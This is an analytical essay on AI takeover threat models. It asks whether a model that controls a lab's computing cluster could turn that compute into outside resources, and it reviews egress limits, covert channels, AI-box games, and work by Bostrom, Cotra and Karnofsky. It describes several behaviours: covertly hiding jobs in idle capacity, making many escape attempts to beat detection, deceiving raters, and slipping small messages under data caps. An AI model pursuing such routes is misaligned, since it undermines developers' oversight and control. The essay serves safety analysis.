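# Turning an AI lab's internal compute into money, hardware and influence outside the lab

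## What control of a computing cluster provides

Companies that develop advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, depend on research clusters. A research cluster is a large set of AI chips, often hundreds of thousands, connected by links fast enough for many chips to work on one problem together. The company uses the cluster to train and test new models and to run its models for its own purposes.

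People who study the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over humans against their will, have asked what would happen if a model gained control of its developer's computing cluster. The model would have a great deal of computation to think with, but its thinking would affect the world outside the lab only once a signal left and someone or something acted on it. Conversion is the step from computation inside the lab to money, hardware or influence outside it. Some people expect conversion to be easy for a capable enough model, so that control of the cluster would be nearly enough for a takeover, while others expect it to be the hard part.

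Compute is processing capacity, measured in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. A trained model consists of its weights, which are a large file of numbers. Anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model. Inference is running a model to produce output. Language models write their output in tokens, which are pieces of text somewhat shorter than a word.

A lab runs inference both for customers and for itself. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that develops it, and expect the most advanced systems to exist inside the developing organisation first. A lab often confines an internally deployed model to a sandbox, a restricted virtual computer meant to contain what the model does. A rogue deployment consists of copies of a model that run without the developer's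 knowledge or permission.

### Size, uses and ownership

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of clusters from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, as the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the three sites could easily be wrong.

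Chips differ in how much arithmetic they do per watt, so H100-equivalents measure computing capacity better than power does. A fleet's size in H100-equivalents is the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI estimated that the largest single site had about 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May 2026 and that the record was doubling every seven months. It projected that several sites would reach about a million by November. A developer usually draws on several sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of 1.7 million H100-equivalents in total for OpenAI and 1.2 million for Anthropic at the end of 2025.

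By the same estimates, OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference for its users. Anthropic uses a larger share for research. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the $8.9 billion the company spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers.

Most of the research share goes to many different jobs rather than a single enormous training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the runs behind OpenAI's released models took about 10% of its research compute spending in 2024. They found 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went on trial runs at various scales, synthetic data (training material that models generate), basic research and models that were never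 released. A research cluster therefore carries a large and changing mix of jobs, in which an extra job is less conspicuous than it would be beside one big run.

OpenAI and Anthropic also own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the software layer Anthropic uses to decide which jobs run on which provider's chips. For a company that rents its hardware this way, "the cluster" is partly a set of contracts and accounts. A model that took over the scheduling software would control what the chips run, but the providers would still own the chips and control access to them.

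### Degrees of control

The mildest kind of control is using spare capacity without being noticed. Epoch AI finds that large data centres typically consume 60–80% of the power they could, because of idle time and maintenance. Denain and Wu point out that research jobs also tend to waste more chip time than final training runs, because chips sit idle between runs, jobs fail and engineers stop to debug. Not all of this capacity is usable, since chips under repair can't run jobs, and a hidden job has to stay small enough that researchers don't notice a longer queue.

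A model could also have the power to direct large jobs, either because staff had delegated the scheduling to it or because it had misled them about what the jobs were for. It could then run big experiments or train a successor to its own specification. Stix and colleagues worry about a scheming model, meaning one that covertly pursues goals its developer does not share. Such a model could accumulate access and resources through the research work the company gives it, without breaking into any system. The developer could still stop any job but would see no reason to.

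The most demanding kind of control is keeping the cluster running after its owner has decided to stop it. Software is not enough for this, because the owner or the cloud company can disconnect the machines, the power supplier can cut the electricity, and the state can order any of them to act. Equipment failures can also stop a data centre. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* describes a day-long failure of the gas turbines at a small site in Virginia, which fell back on diesel generators. It also describes reported outages lasting days at a time at Abilene, caused by problems with power and cooling equipment. On-site generation removes the dependence on the local grid but adds dependence on a fuel supplier and more officials. In New Mexico, for example, the state's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for a planned Oracle and OpenAI campus.

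Although none of these was an attempt to shut down a disobedient AI, they suggest that a cluster needs a steady supply of fuel, repairs and permissions, and that a model could secure those against the owner's will only if it already had people or machines working for it outside. Control in this last sense can't be the starting point of a takeover, because the model would first have to turn a good deal of compute into money, hardware or influence outside the lab.

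### How much thinking a share of a cluster buys

A rough calculation gives the scale. Two formulas do the work:

copies = total tokens per second ÷ tokens per second per copy

worker-years per day = copies × speed relative to a human × 24 hours ÷ 2,000 hours in a working year

A model that can use 10% of a cluster of one million H100-equivalents has the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists an H100's specified speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Inference spends much of its time moving data, so this estimate assumes that the chips achieve a tenth of that speed. It also assumes that each token takes 400 billion operations, which is about right for a model that uses 200 billion of its parameters at a time. Each chip would then produce about 500 tokens a second, and all 100,000 would produce about 50 million.

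If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, the cluster can run a million copies. Many copies share one set of weights in the chips' memory, and here each chip serves ten copies. If a person thinking hard gets through the equivalent of 10 tokens a second, each copy works at five times human speed, day and night, and the million copies do 60,000 worker-years of thinking per day. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume for a comparable Nvidia chip, an outsider would pay $3.6 million to $7.2 million a day for the same capacity.

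The speed of each copy cancels out of the total worker-years, because if copies ran twice as fast there would be half as many, although in practice higher speed reduces efficiency somewhat. The result depends on total output and on the human rate of 10 tokens a second, which is close to a guess because nobody has measured human thought in tokens. If a model needs ten times as many tokens as assumed to do the same work, the estimate falls from 60,000 to 6,000.

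Other estimates are similar in size. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projected that by the end of 2027 the leading company would be running about a million AI copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its compute. A 2022 argument that AI could take over rests largely on similar estimates.

The amount of work scales linearly with the share of the cluster, so 1%, which might be small enough to pass for idle capacity, would still give 6,000 worker-years a day. Even the lowest degree of control provides more thinking than any human organisation can direct at a single problem. Higher degrees mainly add the ability to train new models and run large experiments.

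But a year of human work includes more than the thinking this calculation measures. The calculation also assumes that the model can do the task at all. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* limits a similar estimate, which it calls speculative, to tasks that AI can already perform. A million copies of one model also share the same blind spots, unlike a million people. Extra copies do not speed up steps that must be done in sequence. Some problems also require results from the world, and even for AI research, *AI 2027* expected only 5–10% of compute to be used for running the AIs. Human workers can also sign leases and do physical work, which a model cannot do on its own.

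### From computation to outside resources

To gain anything outside the lab, a model has to complete a chain:

compute → thought → a message or command that leaves → someone or something that acts on it → a resource gained → a resource kept

Suppose a copy devises a trade that it expects to be profitable. The order has to reach a broker, which requires egress, the movement of data out of a protected network. Developers can cap the amount of data that leaves in a given time (an egress limit) or use network isolation to keep a job from reaching the internet or other internal networks. The broker then has to execute the order, the trade has to make money, and the account has to pass the broker's fraud checks, because the copy can't spend a frozen balance. Other plans depend on a person instead of a broker, or on an actuator, which is a robot, factory machine or laboratory instrument that turns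 a signal into a physical effect.

Each of the five arrows is a step that must succeed for the attempt to succeed. If each step has a 50% chance of success, given that the earlier ones have succeeded, the attempt has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵). Even at 80% per step, the chance is only 33%. The simplest reason to doubt that a cluster confers power is that a plan can look likely to succeed at every step and still probably fail.

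However, multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the chance of success for only one attempt along one route. A model with a million copies can prepare many attempts, so this figure can badly understate the danger. If each attempt has about a 3% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 47% with twenty attempts and 96% with a hundred.

The hundred attempts help this much only if they fail for separate reasons. Suppose they all need the same network exit, which has a 50% chance of being open. The overall chance of success then cannot exceed 50%, however many attempts are made. If the exit has a 1% chance of being open, the limit is 1%. Failures also attract attention. Suppose each attempt has a 3% chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of alerting someone who shuts the whole operation down. The chance of succeeding before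 discovery is then 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.10), or about 24%, even with unlimited attempts. The quantities that matter most are therefore how many routes depend on the same condition, and how the chance of success per attempt compares with the chance of discovery.

### Which is scarce, the thought or the links?

Those who consider the cluster decisive argue that a model that can do enough thinking will find an open route to resources outside the lab. The model needs only one route, so the defender has to close all of them, including those no human has imagined. More thinking also improves the odds at each step of an attempt. Raising the chance of success at each of five steps from 50% to 80% makes the whole attempt about ten times as likely to succeed. A model can also rehearse an attempt thousands of times inside the cluster, where failure alerts nobody, before trying it for real.

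Perhaps the best reason to think that internal compute can bring influence outside a lab is that the lab cannot cut every link between its cluster and the outside world without defeating its own purpose. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A company spends that much because it intends to act on what the machines produce. Its staff run the code, read the advice and ship the products, so every day the model's output reaches the outside world through people who already have bank accounts and passwords and can do physical work.

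The opposing view is that links between the cluster and the outside world are scarce, and that more reasoning creates few new ones. A bank takes as long to verify a customer whether one copy of an AI or a million prepared the application. Chips and transformers come from factories that already have other orders to fill. Many steps depend on facts that nobody can deduce from inside the cluster, such as whether a particular guard checks a particular door, and the only way to learn them is to act and risk discovery. No amount of reasoning can send a message over a connection that doesn't physically exist.

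A model that controls a lab's cluster would also face competition from models running elsewhere. *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, from Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together held around 20–30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other people also use models to search for easy profits and poorly secured systems, and some of them are defenders. If an opportunity or flaw can be found just by using more compute, somebody else has probably found it already and either closed it or used it up. This argument is weaker if the model is much more capable than any available outside the lab, since its copies might find what the others had missed.

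## From one sealed machine to a data centre full of copies, 1973 to 2024

The argument over what a computation can achieve from inside a closed system began with an ordinary problem of shared computers. In the early 1970s, customers who shared a machine might want to run somebody else's program, such as a tax calculator, on private data. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could ensure that the program didn't pass the data to the program's owner. A confined program can't transmit information to anyone except its caller. This standard is strict because it must hold even for a program written to leak information.

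Some leaks are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can open later. A less obvious one is the bill that the owner has to receive, because the program could encode data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but not to zero. A program can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, and a second program running at the same time can read the slowdowns as a code. Lampson called a route like this, which was never intended to carry information, a covert channel. It may be very slow, but with suitable encoding it can carry a message reliably as long as the program has any effect on the machine.

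Forbidding a confined program to call on any other program would stop all of this. Lampson thought the rule "quite impractical", because a program that can't use the operating system can't do much useful work, and even sharing the processor opens a channel. He proposed instead that the customer decide in advance what goes into each channel and that the operating system enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. Since this can use a lot of computing resources, a customer who can tolerate some leakage might cap its rate instead. Egress limits for AI data centres apply the same idea.

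Lampson's leaks all need an accomplice outside to read them. An AI trying to affect the world might not have one, and a covert channel is then useless until somebody is willing to listen. Lampson had no reason to block a program's answers to its own customer, who wants them, but those answers are the channel to worry about when people consult an AI.

### The box conversations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, often met people who proposed keeping an advanced AI in sealed hardware with a single text channel to its programmers. He thought an AI much smarter than a human would talk its way out. In 2002 he offered to test this by playing the AI in a private chat with a "gatekeeper" who had resolved not to release it. They would talk for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper held out.

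Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 in July, and both let him out. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, against people who had offered much larger stakes. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped, with three wins in five games overall.

Five games are too few to establish a success rate. Even if they were a random sample, which they weren't, the result would be consistent with any true rate between about 15% and 95%. The gatekeepers also differed, since the first two had said they couldn't imagine any argument that would move them, while Yudkowsky thought the later ones were mostly curious.

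The secrecy is a bigger problem. Both players agreed to reveal only the outcome, so that nobody could read the winning argument and declare themselves immune to it. This makes some sense, but outsiders can't tell whether the argument would work on a trained guard, or whether it depended on the gatekeeper's interest in AI risk. When Michael Wiik objected that a player might lie, Yudkowsky (2002) answered in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that the gatekeeper has the final say on the rules and must announce the release personally. This prevents the AI player from inventing a victory, though the two players could still collude.

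Some rules make the AI's task easier than it would be in a lab. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI, has to keep talking, and must accept the AI player's account of what any test of its claims would show. Other rules make the task harder. The AI player is only human, can't offer real bribes, and doesn't win by tricking the gatekeeper into connecting the AI to the internet, because the release has to be deliberate.

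Other people have played the game since. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports further wins and proposes rule changes. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a defeated gatekeeper's account. These reports add a little evidence, but a gatekeeper who says "no" for two hours has less reason to write about it than one who gives in.

Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. They are good evidence against the claim that a resolute person can always refuse, but weak evidence about institutions. A contributor to *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread on a role-playing game's forum, passed on a colleague's counterexample: many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but very few talk their way out, because a jailer works within a system of checks and penalties. Controlled experiments on AI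 persuasion, which came much later, are a better guide to what a model can get people to do. The games also end when the gatekeeper agrees to the release, so they don't test what the AI could gain afterwards.

### What a sealed mind could work out

To persuade someone, an AI needs some idea of how that person thinks, and a sealed AI might have little evidence of this. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that very little data could be enough. Humanity receives a signal from outside its universe, encoded in flickering stars at one bit per second. Each half-megabyte image takes about a month and a half to arrive, and the next comes ten years later. After three images, scientists have inferred much of the physics of the senders' world. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third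 frame.

The story acknowledges that one bit of data can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Even so, twenty ideal bits could single out one possibility in a million. But a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. Pictures of falling objects reveal much more about the laws of motion than about the habits of the people holding the camera, so a mind could infer gravity from them without learning who has the key to the server room.

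The humans in the story finally get out by persuading the senders to give them internet access, sending instructions to laboratories, and paying an unsuspecting person to mix some vials that arrive in the post. Even in a story about the power of inference, the plan depends on a network, a laboratory and a hired helper. The humans also have half a billion years to think during what the senders experience as three days, which makes them about 60 billion times faster, whereas the copies in the earlier calculation ran at five times human speed.

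In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers suggested developing AI inside a simulated world, where it could act freely without touching ours, and asked whether such a world could be "leakproof". He concluded that a completely leakproof world would be pointless, since people learn nothing from a simulation they can't observe, and observing it already lets information out. A superintelligence that could communicate with people would work out what to say to get released. Chalmers also wanted to restrict what flows in, because an AI with access to human writing could model human psychology without ever talking to anyone. He still thought simulated worlds worthwhile for early and weaker systems. Today's language models are trained on vast amounts of human writing, so their training already breaks his restriction on what flows in.

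Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) examines Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions, the least a useful AI has to do. The paper considers several ways to control an Oracle, including physically isolating it and resetting it between questions so that it can't pursue a plan over several answers. (Lampson had likewise required a confined program to keep no memory between calls.) The paper concludes that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. People consult an Oracle in order to act on its answers, so it can affect the world through them.

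### Bostrom's takeover sequence

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined self-improvement, escape and the use of outside helpers into one sequence. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises the four phases. The last column of this table lists what each phase requires from outside the AI.

| Phase | What happens | Outside helper or machine |
|---|---|---|
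| Pre-criticality | Researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself | Programmers, and the computers and electricity they provide |
| Recursive self-improvement | The AI takes over most of the work of improving itself, and its abilities grow explosively | Sufficient hardware, and owners who leave it running |
| Covert preparation | The AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and, if necessary, escapes human control | A gatekeeper to persuade or a connection to exploit, followed by suppliers, laboratories and people to carry out tasks |
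| Overt implementation | The AI acts openly, perhaps killing humans at the outset to remove opposition | Weapons or factories that it has built through others or seized |

Only the second phase could take place mostly inside a computing cluster. Conversion happens in the third phase, which Bostrom illustrates with a plan much like the one in Yudkowsky's story, in which an AI orders biological materials from commercial laboratories and finds a person to combine them.

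Bostrom expects the AI to manage this because it would have some of six "superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI has a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation in that area. An AI that is better at hacking than all human attackers and defenders together can very probably get out of a data centre, but that follows almost directly from the definition. It is an open question whether an AI could acquire such an ability in the second phase, before it has had much contact with the world. Bostrom thinks it might, since an AI that is very good at AI research could build whatever other skills it lacks.

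The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted the link between intelligence and power. Bostrom's chapter opens with the observation that a fairly small improvement over other animals' brains gave humans control of the planet. Davis pointed out that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect, and he asked whether a supercomputer might be to humans what an elephant is to a mouse. Some readers in the guide's discussion argued that humans 20,000 years ago were about as intelligent as people today, and that most of the difference in power comes from knowledge and tools accumulated since then. A model can get much of that knowledge from its training data, but the tools are all outside the building where it runs.

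### Thinkism and the rest of the world

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, had already objected to stories of this kind. In *Thinkism* (2008) he quoted a version of the mail-order scenario, in which an AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power and, within days, builds nanotechnology. Kelly thought this confused intelligence with work. He used "thinkism" to mean the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by itself. He argued that nobody can learn how cells age just by reading the existing literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations could run faster, but checking them against the real processes would take as long as those processes do.

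Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science, so the disagreement is about how much. One reply is that people have already collected a lot of data that nobody has fully used. It adds that a smarter researcher needs fewer experiments and can run many in parallel, which shortens the total time even though no single experiment gets faster. Some fields, such as mathematics, need no experiments.

A better reply, at least where takeover is concerned, is that an AI doesn't have to cure ageing to gain power. It could make money, win allies and break into computers using methods people already know, without new scientific discoveries. Feedback on a trade or a persuasive message can come within minutes. Kelly's objection is therefore weaker against plans to get money or influence than against plans to build chips or new weapons, where physical processes limit the speed.

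The economist Robin Hanson's objections were about competition. He debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008 and returned to the subject after Bostrom's book appeared. Hanson saw intelligence mainly as a large collection of separate tools and pieces of knowledge, and doubted that one new insight could improve them all at once. He argued that progress normally comes from many small innovations spread across many organisations, which copy each other and trade. It would be very unusual for a single project to start out too small to notice and then overtake everyone else combined.

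Yudkowsky replied that human and chimpanzee brains differ only slightly, yet only humans developed science and industry, so a modest general improvement can have enormous effects. He also expected an AI that could redesign itself to improve in a way no company can, because each improvement would make it better at finding the next. So far, several AI developers have stayed fairly close to each other, which fits Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's. This doesn't settle what would happen if one of them automated its research well before the others.

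### An agent with nothing to gain outside

Most of this debate concerns what a confined AI could do. Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter asked in 2020 whether it would have any reason to do it. They imagined an agent on a computer in a sealed room, together with a human operator who reads its output and enters its rewards. Their interaction is divided into episodes, and opening the door ends the episode. The agent chooses its actions to maximise

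V = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ]

where E is the expected value, r₁ to rₘ are the rewards in the current episode, and m is the number of steps in it. Nothing the agent says can affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then the agent has collected every reward that counts. Money or allies outside would therefore add nothing to V. The agent might still manipulate the operator in the room, but it would gain nothing by using the operator to acquire power elsewhere.

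This would be almost trivial if the agent were certain to understand its situation correctly, but it has to learn from experience how rewards arise, and it could learn the wrong lesson. Suppose it comes to believe that its reward is whatever number later appears in the company's records. That belief predicts every past reward, because the records have always matched what the operator typed, but it would give the agent a reason to influence whoever keeps the records.

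Cohen and his co-authors deal with this by having the agent favour world models that take less memory to compute. They assume that if this preference is strong enough, the agent will reject any model that ties reward to outside events in favour of an equally accurate one that leaves them out. Under this assumption, they prove that the probability of the agent using a safe model approaches one as it gains experience. The agent also learns from a human mentor, who takes over during some episodes, and in the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

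The proof also assumes that the room is really sealed, that the true description of the world is among those the agent considers, and that the agent cares about nothing beyond the current episode. No real computer could run the algorithm in full, and the guarantee applies only in the limit, so the agent might still have a dangerous model early on.

A research cluster meets hardly any of these conditions. Developers want models to work on projects that last for days, and they often judge the work by what happens when somebody uses it. The result is still useful because it separates an agent's motive to influence the outside world from its opportunity to do so. Lampson tried to block a program's means of reaching the outside. Cohen and his co-authors let the operator leave with the answers, but try to ensure that the agent gains nothing from what happens next.

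### From one mind to a workforce

Until about 2020 people usually pictured a single mind in a single machine, and its danger lay in being far cleverer than its guards. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity without being any cleverer than humans. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so whoever can train a human-level model can then run an enormous number of copies on the same hardware. Suppose that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. Then

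10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds in a year) ≈ 300 million

The developer could run about 300 million copies for a year, a number equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The earlier calculation implies only about ten million copies for an entire cluster, though each of those works faster than a person.

Karnofsky also argued that AIs without bodies could earn or steal money, recruit human allies, operate equipment remotely, and set up servers where people couldn't easily switch them off. None of this requires a nanotechnology breakthrough or superhuman persuasion, so Davis's doubts about whether intelligence brings power are a weaker objection here. Hanson's question about rivals still applies, because other developers could run millions of copies too. Karnofsky's argument becomes much more worrying if copies at different companies would side with each other against humans.

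In the same year, Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, described how ordinary training might produce a workforce that turns against its owner. In her scenario, a company trains a model called Alex on a wide range of computer tasks and rewards it according to human ratings. The raters make mistakes, so the behaviour that earns the most reward sometimes includes deceiving them. Once Alex understands that it is in training and knows what the raters look for, it can score well by appearing honest and helpful, whatever its aims are.

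The company then runs many copies of Alex to do research, much of it on AI itself, and the work soon moves faster than people can follow. Good behaviour had earned Alex rewards until then because humans controlled them. Now the copies could get more by taking control of the computers and the rewards, and they would have to stop humans from taking that control back. If training had given Alex some other aim, power would probably be useful for that too. Cotra stated her assumptions that the company is racing its competitors, that this method of training is enough to produce such a capable model, and that the company takes only fairly basic safety measures. She claimed that takeover is the likely result unless developers adopt specific countermeasures, so evidence that such countermeasures work would weaken her claim.

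Alex is close to the opposite of the agent in the sealed room. It works on long projects and isn't sealed off, so the effects of its output feed back into its rewards. It also has less need to trick a gatekeeper than Bostrom's AI, because the company gives it computers to use and staff who carry out its suggestions. Neither Cotra nor Karnofsky worked out in much detail how long an AI in this position would need to gain lasting power outside the company, or how many visible steps that would take. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued in Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (2024) that starting unauthorised copies is far easier than the long work of gaining wealth, weapons or influence.

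## Limits on how much data can leave a data centre, 2024 and 2025

The most direct way for a model to get beyond its developer's reach would be to copy its own weights to a computer elsewhere. In the 2024 proposal *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that this might be unusually easy to prevent because the weights are so large. Emails and source code can leave a network in seconds, but the weights of a leading model take up a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) or more. The text a model writes takes up only about two bytes per token with light compression. A developer could therefore cap outgoing data at a level that lets the text through and holds the weights back. The cap would work even if an attacker, or the model itself, had taken over every server behind it, as long as the equipment enforcing the cap stayed secure.

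The basic formula is

time to leave = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate

At 100 gigabytes a day, an attacker using the whole channel needs ten days to move one terabyte out of the data centre. Customers would receive nothing during that time, so somebody would probably notice. An attacker using only a tenth of the channel needs 100 days.

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, describes the cap on outgoing data as a way to slow theft. A theft that could otherwise be over before anyone reacts lasts long enough for monitoring to detect it. If it takes a couple of years, newer models will have made the stolen one much less valuable. The cap is also simple to check, because fewer than 200 lines of code, or the capacity of the cable alone, can enforce it.

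Greenblatt hoped data limits could keep a model's weights from ever leaving, rather than just delay their departure. If everything the model wrote over its lifetime took up less space than its weights, the developer could set a lifetime data allowance too small for the weights. He thought this possible because a company whose best model writes vastly more text than went into its training would probably do better to spend more on training.

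The example was an imagined GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights, which writes a short book for each of the world's eight billion people. That is 800 trillion tokens. If software could compress them to a tenth of a bit per token, the books would fit into 10 terabytes, a tenth the size of the weights. But that compression rate was optimistic. In an experiment that Fabien Roger ran for the post, small models got below one bit per token, and at one bit the books would take up as much space as the weights. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that upload limits could fairly cheaply stop attackers from extracting the weights unless they breached physical security, for instance by carrying a drive out of the building. He gave about a 60% chance that the limits would at least be a useful line of defence.

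### How customer traffic shrinks the margin

A developer can't set the cap below what its customers need, and a cap of 100 gigabytes a day is very low for a large data centre. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that a group of 72 chips running one large model can write about 1.4 megabytes of text per second. That is about 120 gigabytes a day, so a single group could use up the whole cap.

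Rinberg and colleagues estimate that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text per day and that a leading model's weights are also about a terabyte. With a cap on outgoing data just high enough to serve customers, copying the weights out would then take one day instead of ten.

The traffic estimate is rough and contains an arithmetic error. It scales up from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. At two bytes each, those tokens take up 2 terabytes, not the 500 gigabytes used in the estimate. The estimate also assumes that half the tokens are output and that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter. Correcting the error brings OpenAI's output to 4 terabytes a day, and at that rate the weights could leave in six hours. However, half is probably too high, since models process much more text than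 they generate. If a tenth of the tokens are output, OpenAI's output falls to 0.8 terabytes a day.

A large provider also spreads its traffic over several data centres, each with its own connection and cap. A commenter on the post suggested that in early 2026 each data centre might output 1 to 10 terabytes per day and the weights might take up 1 to 10 terabytes, and the post's author largely agreed. At those figures, the weights could leave in between 2.4 hours and ten days. A real cap would also need some slack for busy periods, which would shorten the time further. A lifetime allowance also looks less promising if the weights are only a few terabytes, since even the 10 terabytes of compressed books would exceed that.

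Developers who send out less data can lower the cap and regain some of the time it would take to extract a model's weights. Greenblatt pointed out that reasoning users don't see can stay inside the data centre, and that a lab could put its researchers' own machines behind the same cap. Developers can also compress the text they send. Rinberg and colleagues losslessly compressed real chatbot conversations to about 9% of their original size, which would let a developer lower the cap enough that extracting the weights would take about ten days instead of one. Research on compressing the weights themselves has shortened that time again, since a smaller file takes less time to send.

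### What Anthropic adopted

Anthropic introduced limits on outbound data, called egress limits, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards from its safety policy. It applied ASL-3 as a precaution because it hadn't established whether the model needed it. The safeguards included more than 100 security controls, most of which followed existing practice at other companies, such as requiring a second person to approve access to the model's weights. The egress limits were less common, and Anthropic called them preliminary and experimental.

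To impose the cap, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which had the early benefit of making suspicious transfers easier to detect. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until an attacker would find it very difficult to take the weights before being caught, even after a serious break-in. It also thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside.

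ASL-3 covers criminals, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that handle the weights. It doesn't cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have such access or can request it. A model that controlled the research cluster would have at least as much access as these insiders, so the standard as a whole offers no assurance against it. The egress limit may be an exception, because a file takes the same time to pass through a cable whoever sends it.

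The limits remained in place in 2026. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists them first among ten notable controls and describes the weights as "multi-terabyte". It doesn't give the permitted rate, so outsiders can't calculate how many days it would take to copy the weights out under the limit. A security blogger's review of the company's next risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the same ten controls and notes that Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them. State attackers were still out of scope, and Anthropic thought no leading developer could keep them out.

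Anthropic began to restrict connections as well as volume. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. A rate limit alone lets a job send anything to anyone if it sends slowly enough, whereas a default block stops even a short message unless that connection has an exception. The block is therefore much more relevant to conversion than a rate limit, although its strength depends on how many exceptions there are and what passes through them.

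Complete isolation is harder, and in May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation reduces productivity, but had mostly left physical security for later. It planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a design with "green lines" for limited remote connections. Although a lab can take training offline, an inference system needs some connection of this kind to deliver its answers.

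### What fits under a cap

An egress limit restricts how many bytes can leave a data centre, but messages that move money or persuade people are very small. Under a limit of 100 gigabytes a day, sending out a one-terabyte model would take ten days, but the same daily allowance could carry about 33 million messages of three kilobytes (roughly 500 words) each. The table compares some illustrative sizes, assuming that the sender has the whole channel.

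| What leaves | Size | Time at 100 GB a day | Time at 1 TB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 500-word message | 3 KB | 3 milliseconds | 0.3 milliseconds |
| A design for a machine part | 10 MB | 9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| An adapter, a small file that specialises an existing model | 100 MB | 86 seconds | 9 seconds |
| The weights of a model | 1 TB | 10 days | 1 day |
| The weights of a larger model | 5 TB | 50 days | 5 days |

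Lowering the cap doesn't solve this. The developer would have to set it at 3 megabytes a day to hold a cluster to a thousand 500-word messages a day. A terabyte of weights would then take about 900 years to leave, but the company would lose its customers because it could not send them enough data.

The cap holds back most of the model's reasoning, but it may not stop the conclusions, which are usually much shorter. In the earlier calculation, a model using a tenth of a very large cluster generated 50 million tokens a second, or about 8.6 terabytes a day. Only about 1% of that could leave under a cap of 100 gigabytes. However, a million copies could spend all day choosing one trade, and the order might take a few hundred bytes.

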